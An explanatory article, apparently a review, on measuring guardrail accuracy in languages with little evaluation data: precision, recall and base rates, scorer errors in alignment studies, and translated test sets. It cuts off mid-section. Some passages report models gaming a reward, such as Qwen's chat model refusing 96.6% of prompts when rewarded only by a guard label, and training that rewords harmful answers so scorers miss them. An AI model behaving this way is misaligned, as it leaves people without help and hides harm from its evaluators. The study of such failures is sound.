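# Measuring guardrail accuracy in a language with little evaluation data

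## Guardrails, labelled test sets and what a new language lacks

A guardrail is a filter that checks the text going into or coming out of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and decides whether it is harmful. Companies use guardrails to block a request for bomb-making instructions before it reaches the model, or to withhold a harmful answer. To measure how often a guardrail is right, developers have to run it on a labelled test set, a collection of examples that people have already judged to be harmful or harmless. English has many such sets, but most languages have few or none, so a developer can turn on a guardrail in those languages without a reliable way to tell whether it works.

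### What a guard model takes in and gives back

Many guardrails are guard models, which are language models that developers have trained further to label text. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model for 17 languages. The model takes a user's prompt and, optionally, a chat model's answer. It labels the prompt as harmful or safe and lists any categories of harm. It labels the answer in the same way and also marks whether the answer refuses the request.

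Qwen3Guard, released by Alibaba's model team Qwen (2025), takes a longer input, which contains the conversation, a definition of the task, a safety policy, a list of categories and a required output format. It classifies text as safe, unsafe or "controversial", a level Qwen added for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. The operator chooses between a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe.

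Some papers also use "guardrail" for a chat model's own refusal of a harmful request, which needs no separate filter. Refusals are worth distinguishing from a guard model's verdicts, because a refusal is text the chat model writes, while a verdict is a label on text that somebody else wrote. Kumar and colleagues give refusal its own label because a chat model may refuse a harmless question or answer a harmful one with harmless generalities. Confusing the two can also lead readers to credit a filter with the chat model's refusals. In one test in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only guards blocked 0 of 100 harmful requests that arrived through a channel other than text, so any refusal a user met had to come from the chat model.

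Findings about languages need the same care. In 2024, tests with MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, found that chat models produced harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages (those with little digital text or few tools and datasets) as in well-supplied ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026 and found that the gap had largely closed for the most capable ones. But both results concern what chat models write, and a guard model used with one of those chat models could still be poor at Swahili.

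A preference model, by contrast, scores an answer by how much people would prefer it. One of Qwen's training experiments used both kinds of model. The team first rewarded a small chat model only when the guard model labelled its output safe. In the mode without step-by-step reasoning, the chat model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. In a second run, a preference model supplied the reward, which the team capped at −10 if the guard found the output unsafe and at −5 if the answer was a refusal. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and a separate guard model still rated 98.1% of the output safe. A guard model can rate a useless answer as safe, so the accuracy of one kind of model doesn't indicate the accuracy of the other.

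### Measuring against known labels

Without labels, all that anyone can observe is how often a guardrail raises a flag. If it flags 9 prompts out of 200 in a new language, that could mean careful filtering of mostly innocent text or near-total blindness. Labels separate these cases. Take a test set with 100 harmful and 100 safe prompts, and a guardrail that behaves like this:

| | Flagged | Let through |
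|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful prompts | 80 | 20 |
| 100 safe prompts | 10 | 90 |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers.

- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags: 80/100 = 0.80.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags: 10/100 = 0.10. (One minus this is called specificity.)
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 80/90 = 0.89.
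- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.84.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: 170/200 = 0.85.

Any of these metrics can mislead on its own. A filter that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags only the most blatant cases can have high precision even though it misses the rest. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, therefore recommends reading precision and recall together. F1 combines the two but ignores the safe items that the guardrail correctly lets through, which is a serious weakness in a metric that many papers use as their headline result. In the example above, a filter that flags all 200 prompts still gets an F1 of 0.67, and it would get 0.95 if 90% of the test prompts were harmful. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guardrail adapted to one local linguistic context, reports the false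 positive rate separately because false alarms had annoyed users and raised maintenance costs in guardrails its team had run.

The four numbers also depend on the guardrail's threshold for flagging. An ordinary classifier outputs a score, and the operator chooses the score above which it flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually also increases false alarms. A guard model built on a language model tends to output only "safe" or "unsafe", with the threshold fixed inside the model. *TWGuard* recovers a score from the probability the model assigned to the first word of its verdict, and measures precision and recall across all thresholds.

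Nor is a label a plain fact about a text, since it records somebody's policy. Qwen ran its largest guard model on two English test sets of prompts. On Aegis, which has strict labels, the strict mode reached an F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) and the loose mode 76.0. On OpenAI's moderation set, which is more permissive, the order turned round, with 68.8 for strict and 81.3 for loose. The model was the same throughout. (Qwen's published averages take the better mode for each test set, so they are somewhat flattering. An operator in a language with no test set would not know which mode to pick.)

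### Why a balanced test set misleads about everyday use

Half the prompts in the example are harmful, but the share in ordinary chat traffic is presumably much lower. If 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful and the guardrail's recall and false positive rate stay the same, it catches 80 of the 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 990 prompts. Precision is then 80/1,070, or about 7.5%.

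The general formula, with π for the share of harmful items (the prevalence, or base rate), is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

| Share harmful | Harmful prompts flagged, per 10,000 | Safe prompts flagged, per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 0.075 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.008 |

F1 falls along with precision, to 0.14 at a prevalence of 1%. Accuracy rises to 0.90, though a filter that never flags anything would score 0.99. So recall and the false positive rate are the two figures worth carrying over from a test set to a live service, and the rest have to be recalculated for that service's traffic.

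The effect is large enough to change which system looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculated it for detectors of AI-generated images, where the same arithmetic applies. At a prevalence of 1%, a single detector had a precision of 0.57 and a combination of several detectors only 0.13, because the combination's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared language models used as content moderators, scoring each by (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the prevalence of harmful content and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Lower scores are better. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest score when prevalence was 5% or less, and Gemma-2-9B only when harmful content was common and misses were weighted heavily. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest score in most other conditions, but its results come from a single run that the study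 treats as indicative only.

A better guardrail helps. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts one in a thousand harmless interactions. If one interaction in a thousand is an attack, the defence has a precision of 47.4%, which may be acceptable if an interruption does little harm. But a false positive rate that low is hard to establish in a new language. The guardrail in the running example would need a false positive rate of about 0.8% to reach 50% precision at a prevalence of 1%, and on a test set with 100 safe prompts, a single false alarm gives a measured rate of 1%.

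A guard's measured false alarm rate also depends on which safe prompts are in the test. Test builders often include harmless requests that look dangerous. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, one guard that handles both images and text blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests. Its block rate was only about 20 points lower on deliberately difficult safe requests, but at least 85 points lower on ordinary ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends adjusting the false alarm rate to the harmless traffic a service actually gets, and reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences, since operators rarely know the true one. That range will probably have to be wide in a language where nobody has labelled a sample of real conversations.

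### Three things a language can lack

"Low-resource" sounds like a single condition. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, separate three.

Data scarcity is a shortage of text for training models. Researchers usually estimate it from a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, or from its number of Wikipedia articles. Evaluation scarcity is the absence of test sets made for the language. Institutional scarcity means that the language has too few research groups and people able to label examples, and that its speakers have little say in how others build the tests.

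Bengali has some 230 million native speakers, but researchers still commonly class it as low-resource because little digital text exists in it. It is now better served by evaluation benchmarks than many languages, with two dedicated ones from 2026, BanglaGuard and BengaliMoralBench. Mustafa and Wu observe that native-authored test sets (written in the language by its speakers) tend to appear where an institution has invested, as for Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali. They find that Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely missing. However, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists a Kazakh and Russian benchmark called Qorgau and three efforts covering African languages.

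The distinction is useful because a guard model can run into data scarcity and evaluation scarcity at different points. Qwen trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million samples, of which only 5.6% were in languages outside a named group of thirteen, and tried to ease this data scarcity with machine translation. Qwen also states that the model supports 119 languages and dialects, but its multilingual tests cover forty languages for prompts and seventeen for answers, so most of the claimed languages have no score. One cannot infer the missing scores from English. On the prompt test in the same report, an older guard model, WildGuard-7B, had an F1 of 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic, which is a widely spoken language.

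A dataset whose name or description includes a language may contain few examples in it. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited such claims one language at a time and found that many were unsupported. For the African languages in their study, they found no native-language examples on self-harm or sexual content. Without such examples, evaluators cannot compute recall for those categories, however large the dataset is.

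### How far existing benchmarks reach

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks (shared test sets with a fixed scoring method) published between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 27 concern safety and 10 test general abilities such as answering questions. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks centre on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 general ones. So people know how to collect native data in these languages, but safety researchers have been slower to do it.

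Across all 37, Mustafa and Wu count 8 as fully native-authored, 2 as fully translated from English, 2 as fully synthetic (written by models) and 25 as mixtures. The count of 2 understates the use of translation, because the mixtures include PolyGuard, whose test set of 29,000 items Kumar and colleagues made by translating an English one. Translation remains the usual source of safety data in these languages, as Lemofouet and colleagues also conclude.

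The review scores each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine aspects of its design. The 27 safety benchmarks score lowest on dialects and code-switching (mixing languages within a conversation or sentence), with an average of 0.44 and 18 scores of zero. They average 0.78 on both native speakers' involvement in checking the material and readiness for real deployment, and only one, S-Eval, reports use in a live production setting. Locally derived categories of harm average 0.81. Analysis of over-refusal (wrongly blocking or declining safe requests) averages 0.93; seven benchmarks ignore it and only five measure it systematically. This gap is probably the most damaging for guardrails, because a test set with no safe prompts gives no false positive rate, which is needed to calculate precision at any prevalence.

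These scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Mustafa did all the scoring, and Wu then re-scored 12 of the 37 without seeing the first ratings. The two gave the same score in 51% of cases. They were within one point of each other in 92% of cases, but that is easy on a scale of 0, 1 and 2. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was a moderate 0.43 overall and only 0.21 for native data and for dialect coverage. Some individual scores look debatable. For example, AraSafe has 12,000 prompts collected from 110 native Arabic speakers but gets 1 out of 2 for native data. The authors settled the disagreements against the source papers and tightened their definitions afterwards. The broad finding on dialects seems reliable enough because so many scores are zero, but small differences between averages mean little.

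### Why English comes first

Safety research favours English well before anyone builds a guardrail. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that the lead of English-only papers grew from 5 to 83. Chinese received about a tenth of the attention English did despite having plenty of text, speakers and laboratories, so a lack of data cannot be the whole explanation. About half of the English-only papers do not state which language they studied. Of 24 leading models, only 5 have developer reports that mention both safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) in more than one language.

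*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) attributes the dominance of English to the supply of data, access to computing power, money and who gets to take part in research, and argues that these factors reinforce one another. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a similar loop in safety work, in which models see little of a language in training and so represent it badly. This limits what any later safety training can achieve, and the benchmarks for that language are too poor to expose the problem.

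## What can be concluded about an alignment method without a test set

The shortage of labelled examples also limits what researchers can claim about alignment methods, the training procedures meant to make a model behave as intended. To show that a method works in Swahili, researchers usually give the model harmful Swahili prompts before and after training, and have a program count the harmful answers. If nobody has measured that program's accuracy in Swahili, a lower count may mean that the model gives fewer harmful answers or that the program misses more of them.

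Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested whether English training data alone can make a model less toxic in other languages. They trained models on 24,576 pairs of answers, all in English, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. They then gave the models toxic opening phrases in 17 languages, sampled 25 continuations of each, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the share of prompts with at least one continuation flagged as toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

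We can read this as a fall in toxicity only if we trust Perspective API in all 17 languages. Li and colleagues chose those languages because the classifier supports them, so the study has no results for languages that lack a classifier. Even in a supported language, the classifier may be inaccurate on text that a model wrote. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that such classifiers were trained on forum comments and are not intended for scoring a language model's output.

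### How a scorer's errors change the result

Call any program that labels answers as harmful or safe a scorer. It may be a toxicity classifier, a guard model or a judge model (a language model that researchers prompt to grade other models' outputs). Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are harmful, and that the scorer has a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1. It flags 24 of the 40 harmful answers and 6 of the 60 safe ones, so the observed harm rate is 30%. In general,

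observed rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge model's errors in the same way, by its sensitivity and specificity. It notes that the raw judged rate is generally a biased estimate of the true rate.

If the scorer makes the same errors before and after training, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

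observed change = (recall − false positive rate) × true change.

With the numbers above, the scorer would measure a true fall from 40% to 20% as a fall from 30% to 20%, which is the right direction but only half the improvement. The false positive rate also sets a floor, since the scorer would measure 10% harm even for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

Recall matters more when the observed rate is very low. False alarms can only add flags, so the true rate is at most the observed rate divided by the recall. If a scorer flags 4% of answers and has a recall of 0.8, at most 5% are harmful. At a recall of 0.2, the true rate could be as high as 20%. So a low observed rate means that the scorer raised few false alarms, but we can't infer from it how much harm the scorer missed.

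This applies to mGPT's 3.9%. Perspective API can't have raised many false alarms on the trained model's text, because with 25 continuations per prompt, even a 1% false positive rate would flag at least one continuation for 22% of harmless prompts if the errors were independent. But the score doesn't rule out that the classifier missed toxic text in, say, Hindi. Li and colleagues have some evidence that depends less on the classifier. They found parts of the network that respond to toxic prompts in several languages, and these parts responded less after the English training. That makes a real effect more plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in each language.

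### When training changes the errors

The formula for the observed change assumes that the scorer grades both versions of the model equally well. Training can break this assumption because it changes how the model writes. Suppose a method leaves true harm at 40% but teaches the model to word harmful answers so that the scorer catches only half as many. Recall drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and the observed harm rate drops to 18%.

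| | True harm rate | Recall | False positive rate | Observed harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 30% |
| After a method that halves harm | 20% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20% |
| After a method that only changes wording | 40% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 18% |

The useless method gets the better score. Allowing for errors that change, the full formula is

observed change = (new recall − new false positive rate) × true change + change in recall × old true rate + change in false positive rate × (1 − old true rate).

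For the useless method, the only term that isn't zero is the middle one, −0.3 × 40%, or −12 percentage points.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed in *Safer or Luckier?* that wording alone can have this kind of effect. They added an apology to the start of language models' answers and changed nothing else, so an answer might open with a refusal and then supply the requested conspiracy tweets anyway. They then asked 11 judge models which was safer, the original or the altered answer. The right response was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, and most of the other judges leaned the same way.

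In a more realistic test, the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers and had the judges compare them with another model's. This raised the first model's win rate by 10 to 15 points with five of the judges, but lowered it by 8 points with another, Command R. Safety training often teaches models to apologise, so a trained model could score higher because of this bias without becoming safer. The judges in the study are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less susceptible. However, the study also found that agreement with human labels poorly predicted which judges would resist this kind of bias, so a high agreement score doesn't show that a newer judge would.

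An alignment experiment also provides some evidence. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained a model to be less harmful in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. They used GPT-4 to label the answers, then had native speakers label a sample from each version of the model. They published the two harm rates and the share of answers on which GPT-4 and the native speakers agreed. The two right-hand columns below follow from those figures if we treat the human labels as correct.

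| Model | Harmful, per GPT-4 | Harmful, per people | Agreement | Implied recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned on preferred answers | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| DPO only | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The calculation uses the fact that every disagreement is either a miss or a false alarm. For the model before safety training, there were 33.2 disagreements per 100 answers, and people found 25.9 more harmful answers than GPT-4 did. That works out at about 29.6 misses and 3.7 false alarms. GPT-4 therefore caught roughly 27 of the 56.7 harmful answers, a recall of 0.48. (These values are approximate because the GPT-4 rates are averages over ten random samples, which may not match the answers that people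 labelled.)

According to the human labels, fine-tuning cut the harm rate by 31 percentage points. The rate measured by GPT-4 fell by almost 20 points, but it would have fallen by only about 12 if GPT-4 had kept the error rates it had on the original model. So more than a third of the measured improvement seems to come from a change in GPT-4's errors. The GPT-4 measurement still understates the fall in percentage points, but it overstates the relative reduction, which is 64% by GPT-4's labels and 55% by the human labels.

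Changed wording is only one possible reason. Fine-tuning may have removed the most blatant harm first, leaving answers that are harder to judge. Mistakes in the human labels would also lower the apparent recall more when harmful answers are rare. The published figures can't show which of these explanations is right, but if either of the first two is, the score would make the trained model look better than it is.

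GPT-4's agreement with people rises from 66.8% to 81.8% with fine-tuning, which Aakanksha and colleagues read as support for using GPT-4 as the judge. But much of that rise comes from the fine-tuned model giving more safe answers. A judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with people on 74.4% of the fine-tuned model's answers.

### When the same model selects the data and grades the result

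A related problem arises when researchers use one classifier both to choose the training data and to grade the trained model. Any harm the classifier systematically misses then affects the model and the measurement in the same way. Suppose the scorer with a recall of 0.6 always misses the same kind of harm. Of 40 harmful answers in 100, it detects 24 and misses 16. If researchers use it to filter the training data, and the model then stops giving the kinds of answer it detects, the true harm rate falls to 16%. The scorer now flags 8.4% of answers, all of them false alarms among the 84 safe ones. Another round of filtering with the same classifier wouldn't help, because it misses all the remaining harm.

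Welbl and colleagues ran into this problem with English models. They filtered training data with Perspective API and also used it to grade the results. When they filtered the model's outputs, they used a separate classifier so that Perspective wouldn't be both filter and grader. Human ratings confirmed that the methods had reduced toxicity, and models with lower classifier scores mostly had lower human scores too. But after strong filtering, most of the outputs that Perspective rated as very likely toxic were false alarms.

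This could happen without the classifier getting worse, since precision falls with prevalence. But it does mean that lowering the toxicity score further may achieve little. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A model could improve its score by avoiding the word, and Welbl and colleagues found that filtering made their models worse at producing text about marginalised groups.

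The Alignment Prism experiment has a similar loop, because GPT-4 chose the better of two answers to each training prompt and later graded the models trained on its choices. The human labels provide an outside check on the four models in the table above, but not on every result. For example, Aakanksha and colleagues report that fine-tuning on GPT-4's preferred answers reduced harm more than fine-tuning on randomly chosen ones, by 7.4% or 12.2% depending on the data mixture. The published human comparison leaves out the model trained on random choices, so only GPT-4's grades support this result.

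A second classifier removes the circularity only if it makes different mistakes from the first. That may be hard to arrange in a language with little data, where both classifiers may have learned from translations of the same English examples.

### Three claims and their evidence

Two more recent projects make broader claims about languages with little data. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) presents a small guard model trained on 13 languages and said to support 100. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an alignment method that aims to carry safety training over to languages absent from the training data. The table compares their evidence with that of the Alignment Prism.

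| | Aakanksha and colleagues | Bansal and Mishra | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Training reduces harm in every language tested | One guard model works across 100 languages | Safety training in three languages carries over to others |
| Languages tested | 6 | 24 in the main tests, 11 of them low-resource and absent from training | 10, of which 7 absent from training |
| Origin of prompts | Native speakers, plus translations from English | Mostly machine translation from English | MultiJail and a translated English set |
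| Who labelled | GPT-4, with people labelling a sample | Labels carried over from the English originals | GPT-4o, with people checking 200 answers |
| Scorer checked in each language? | Checked against people, but with the six languages pooled | The guard is itself the scorer; many languages have no score of their own | Yes, on a small sample from one model |
| What the evidence supports | A real reduction overall and the order of four models, but not the remaining level of harm | Transfer to translated prompts in the languages tested | A large fall in Swahili is likely, but its size is uncertain |

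#### CREST

CREST is a guard model, so the accuracy to measure is its own. Bansal and Mishra used an existing multilingual encoder, a network that turns text into vectors, to sort 100 languages into eight groups based on how similarly it represents them. They picked one or two languages with plenty of data from each group, translated an English safety dataset into them, and trained the guard on the result. They expected what the guard learned in Hindi, for example, to carry over to other languages in Hindi's group.

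On six translated test sets, the larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 86.3 in English, 83.9 in Hausa and 86.3 in Javanese, even though it had no training examples in the last two languages. Bansal and Mishra also found that a model trained on Hindi scored 83.9 on Assamese tests, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. This suggests that transfer works well for translated English, but it can't show how much native-authored Assamese would add, because machine translation produced both the Assamese training data and the tests.

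Results on material collected without translation are mixed. CREST did fairly well on IndicSafe, where the larger version had an F1 of 81.8. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of culturally specific examples, that version scored only 56.8. The models also ranked differently there. The smaller version of CREST beat the larger one by almost 13 points, and DuoGuard, a rival guard with the lowest average on the English tests, came first. Harder examples could partly explain the drop in scores, but Bansal and Mishra themselves treat the weak result as a sign of what translated tests leave out. The claim that CREST works in 100 languages extends the results to languages in which nobody has published a score for the model.

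#### LASA

Yang and colleagues build on the observation that a model's middle layers tend to group sentences by meaning, while its early and late layers group them by language. They train a small classifier on a middle layer to recognise harmful requests, then train the model to use the classifier's output when it answers. The safety training uses only English, Chinese and Korean.

LASA's most striking result is in Swahili. On MultiJail, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer from Qwen2.5-7B fell from 56% to 13%. Six competing methods left it between 44% and 57%. GPT-4o graded the answers and had also written the refusals used as training targets. The competing methods used the same refusals, so this overlap gives LASA no obvious advantage over them, but it could inflate the measured safety of all the trained models relative to the untrained one.

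Yang and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o, against human labels on 200 answers from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o was right on 96.5% of them on average. Its accuracy was lowest in Swahili, at 80%, and Swahili is also the language of the ten where the method's gain is largest. If the 200 answers were spread evenly across the languages, 80% means 16 out of 20, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 58% to 92%. The published figure also doesn't separate missed harm from false alarms, which have opposite effects on the score.

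Such errors can shift an observed rate from the true one by at most the share of wrong labels. If 20% of the labels were wrong in each set of Swahili answers, the true rate of harm would be at least 36% before LASA and at most 33% after it. LASA would still reduce harm, though perhaps by only three percentage points. But it might no longer beat the best competing method, whose observed 44% could correspond to a true rate as low as 24%. This worst case is unlikely, because all of GPT-4o's errors would have to be missed harm in LASA's answers and false alarms in the competitor's. The calculation also leaves out incoherent answers, which the judge's instructions would count as safe. LASA therefore probably does help in Swahili, but 13% is not a dependable estimate of the harm that remains.

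### When a ranking survives a poor scorer

Researchers can reply that they don't need the exact harm rate. They want to know which of several methods works best, and a poor scorer may be good enough for that. The algebra supports them up to a point. The first formula can be rewritten as

observed rate = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × true rate.

If recall and the false positive rate are the same for every method, and recall is the higher of the two, the observed rate of harm rises steadily with the true rate and the ranking is correct, apart from sampling noise. This holds even if recall is only 0.3. If the two are equal, the score contains no information about harm, and if recall is lower, the ranking is reversed. If a scorer hardly flags anything in a language, its score contains little information about harm, and all methods will look about equally safe.

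A poor scorer also makes true differences harder to distinguish from noise. When its recall minus its false positive rate is 0.5, measured differences are on average half their true size, so researchers need roughly four times as many prompts to detect them as they would with a perfect scorer.

The condition that errors be the same across methods is harder to meet. In the running example, the method that truly halves harm gets an observed rate of 20%. A rival whose wording cuts recall to 0.3 would get a lower observed rate whenever its true harm rate was below 50%. When errors are unequal, the ranking is still correct only if the true difference between methods is large enough to outweigh the distortion. This seems to have been the case in the Alignment Prism, where GPT-4 and people ranked all four models in the same order even though GPT-4's implied recall ranged from 0.36 to 0.48.

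Close results are much less reliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can make the wrong one appear better. It recommends reporting the difference in judge quality between the two models, with a confidence interval, and treating a clear difference as a strong warning against assuming shared error rates. If judge quality means recall minus the false positive rate, even a difference of zero doesn't establish that the error rates are shared. A scorer with recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1 on one model, and 0.7 and 0.2 on another, has the same quality on both but adds 10 percentage points to the second model's observed harm rate.

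The ranking argument also applies only within one language or dialect. After Welbl and colleagues filtered a model's training data, Perspective API flagged at least one continuation for 22% of prompts in African-American English, compared with 14% in White-aligned English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for the two dialects.

Checking these conditions requires people to label answers from each method in the language concerned. A small labeled sample can reveal large differences in the scorer's errors, and researchers can also use it to correct the observed rates. Yang and colleagues checked their judge on only one model, so their check can't show whether the judge scores LASA's refusals and a competitor's the same way. Aakanksha and colleagues had people label answers from all four models but pooled the languages, so the models' order, though correct overall, could still be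 wrong in Hindi or Arabic.

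## Translating an existing test set

Most teams that need labelled examples in a new language translate an English test set and keep its labels. Nobody has to judge the prompts again, so a team can turn 1,000 labelled English prompts into labelled Bengali ones in a few hours. But the labels stay correct only if each translated prompt is as harmful or as harmless as the original, and most of the usual translation checks don't establish that.

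### What translation offers

Translating a test set with a language model is cheap. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used one to translate seven English datasets into 11 languages. Four test safety (StrongREJECT, JBB-Behaviors, WildJailbreak and XSTest), one contains real chatbot conversations (WildChat), and two contain mathematics problems. The projected cost for about 23,000 translated items was $97, excluding the pilot and any repairs. That would pay for about eight hours of human labelling at the $12 an hour that Kumar and colleagues paid their annotators.

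A translated test set also keeps the original's design, including any safe prompts. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, so anyone who translates it can measure a guardrail's false positive rate. Many test sets for low-resource languages don't allow this.

Third, translation lets researchers compare languages prompt by prompt. Suppose a guard catches 80% of 200 harmful prompts in English and 70% of 200 in Thai. If the two sets are unrelated, the 10-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. If they are translations of each other, and the guard catches 15% of the prompts only in English and 5% only in Thai, the margin shrinks to 6 points. Unrelated sets would need nearly twice as many prompts for the same margin.

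Translating a test set depends on having a good translator. Kumar and colleagues left low-resource languages out of PolyGuard because they found no translation models that were good enough, so the method is weakest in the languages that most need test data.

### Choosing the English sources

Testing a guard model requires labels for the prompts themselves. Some well-known safety sets lack them because their builders wanted to see how a chat model would answer. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced one such set, XSafety, which has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. Kumar and colleagues point out that some prompts in XSafety and MultiJail are innocuous, even though they might lead a chat model to write something harmful. Before testing guards on these sets, they had GPT-4o label the prompts, once under each of two safety policies.

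Skipping this step can distort a comparison between languages. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested several guards on XSafety and published each guard's recall and F1, which are enough to calculate precision. For the Qwen-based version of PolyGuard, precision is 74% in English and 100% in all six other languages. The other guards show the same pattern. None of these guards is likely to be 100% precise, so every prompt was probably labelled harmful in the non-English versions of XSafety, while some were labelled safe in the English version. PolyGuard's recall was 80% in English and between 44% and 47% in the other languages, and an unknown part of that drop comes from the difference in labels.

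### Choosing a translator

The best translator varies by language. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge translations from two openly available models, TowerInstruct and NLLB. For Chinese prompts, it rated 162 of TowerInstruct's 1,725 translations as bad, compared with 401 of NLLB's. For Hindi, which TowerInstruct doesn't support, it rated 1,691 of TowerInstruct's translations as bad, compared with 69 of NLLB's. The team used these two models to translate PolyGuard's training data. For the test set, they had GPT-4o translate each text, criticise its own translation and then revise it.

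Al Sahili and colleagues compared more translators, though only in Thai. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking write three sets of instructions: one prioritized structure, one the meaning that the benchmark depends on, and one fluency. They tried each set with five translation models on 70 items. GPT-5.1 with the meaning-focused instructions produced 70 structurally valid outputs, and GPT-5-mini produced 68. They chose GPT-5-mini because its projected cost was $97, compared with $145 for GPT-5.1. They did not measure the accuracy of the translations in the pilot.

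Chat models may refuse to translate harmful text. With the same instructions, GPT-4o produced five invalid outputs out of 70, some of which looked like refusals. Joshi and colleagues chose Google Translate partly because it doesn't refuse such text.

The effect of a translator's refusals on a guard's score depends on whether the team drops them or leaves them in the test set. Suppose that 20 of 100 harmful prompts are extreme, and that a guard catches 19 of those and 61 of the other 80, for a recall of 0.80. If the translator refuses the extreme prompts and the team drops them, measured recall falls to 61/80, or 0.76. If the refusals stay in, the test set contains 20 apologies labeled "harmful". The guard should let these through, but each one then counts as a miss, so measured recall falls to 0.61.

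A translator can also soften a request without refusing it, which is harder to notice because the output looks like an ordinary translation. Al Sahili and colleagues told their translator to make prompts neither safer nor more harmful, and a judge model later rated 0.3% of the translated safety prompts and conversations as softened. The figure for WildChat was 0.6%.

### Checking structure and repairing failures

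Format is the easiest thing to check. A program can confirm that the output is readable, that no field is empty, and that a translated conversation has the same number of messages as the original, in the same order. In the WildChat and WildJailbreak subsets, 978 of the 6,820 intended translations (14%) failed such checks. This was about five times the failure rate in the pilot, so the pilot's 70 Thai items were a poor guide to production in 11 languages.

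Al Sahili and colleagues repaired the failures by retranslating the English originals, this time with GPT-4o and stricter instructions. They didn't patch the broken output because that could have carried its omissions into the new version. The first pass recovered 392 items and left 586. Later passes, which the team didn't fully log, reduced the failures to four WildChat conversations, three in Bengali and one in Polish. Final coverage of the two subsets was 6,816 out of 6,820, or 99.94%. The team has no comparable repair log for the other five datasets.

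That figure depends on which items are counted. All 6,816 accepted items pass the structural checks, so a team that counted only those could report 100%. Leaving out four conversations does little harm, but the 586 still missing after the first repair pass were 8.6% of the intended set. If those were mostly long or especially harmful texts, dropping them would have changed what the test measured. Reporting missing items by language lets readers judge the effect.

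A structurally valid output may still be untranslated. A language detector found that 274 items, 1.2% of those audited, were still in English. Of these, 179 came from XSTest, where they made up 3.6% of the translated prompts. Guards tend to do better in English, so untranslated items would usually inflate their scores. The team marked these items and excluded them from comparisons between languages.

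### Checking meaning automatically

Researchers commonly use three automatic measures of whether a translation means the same as its source.

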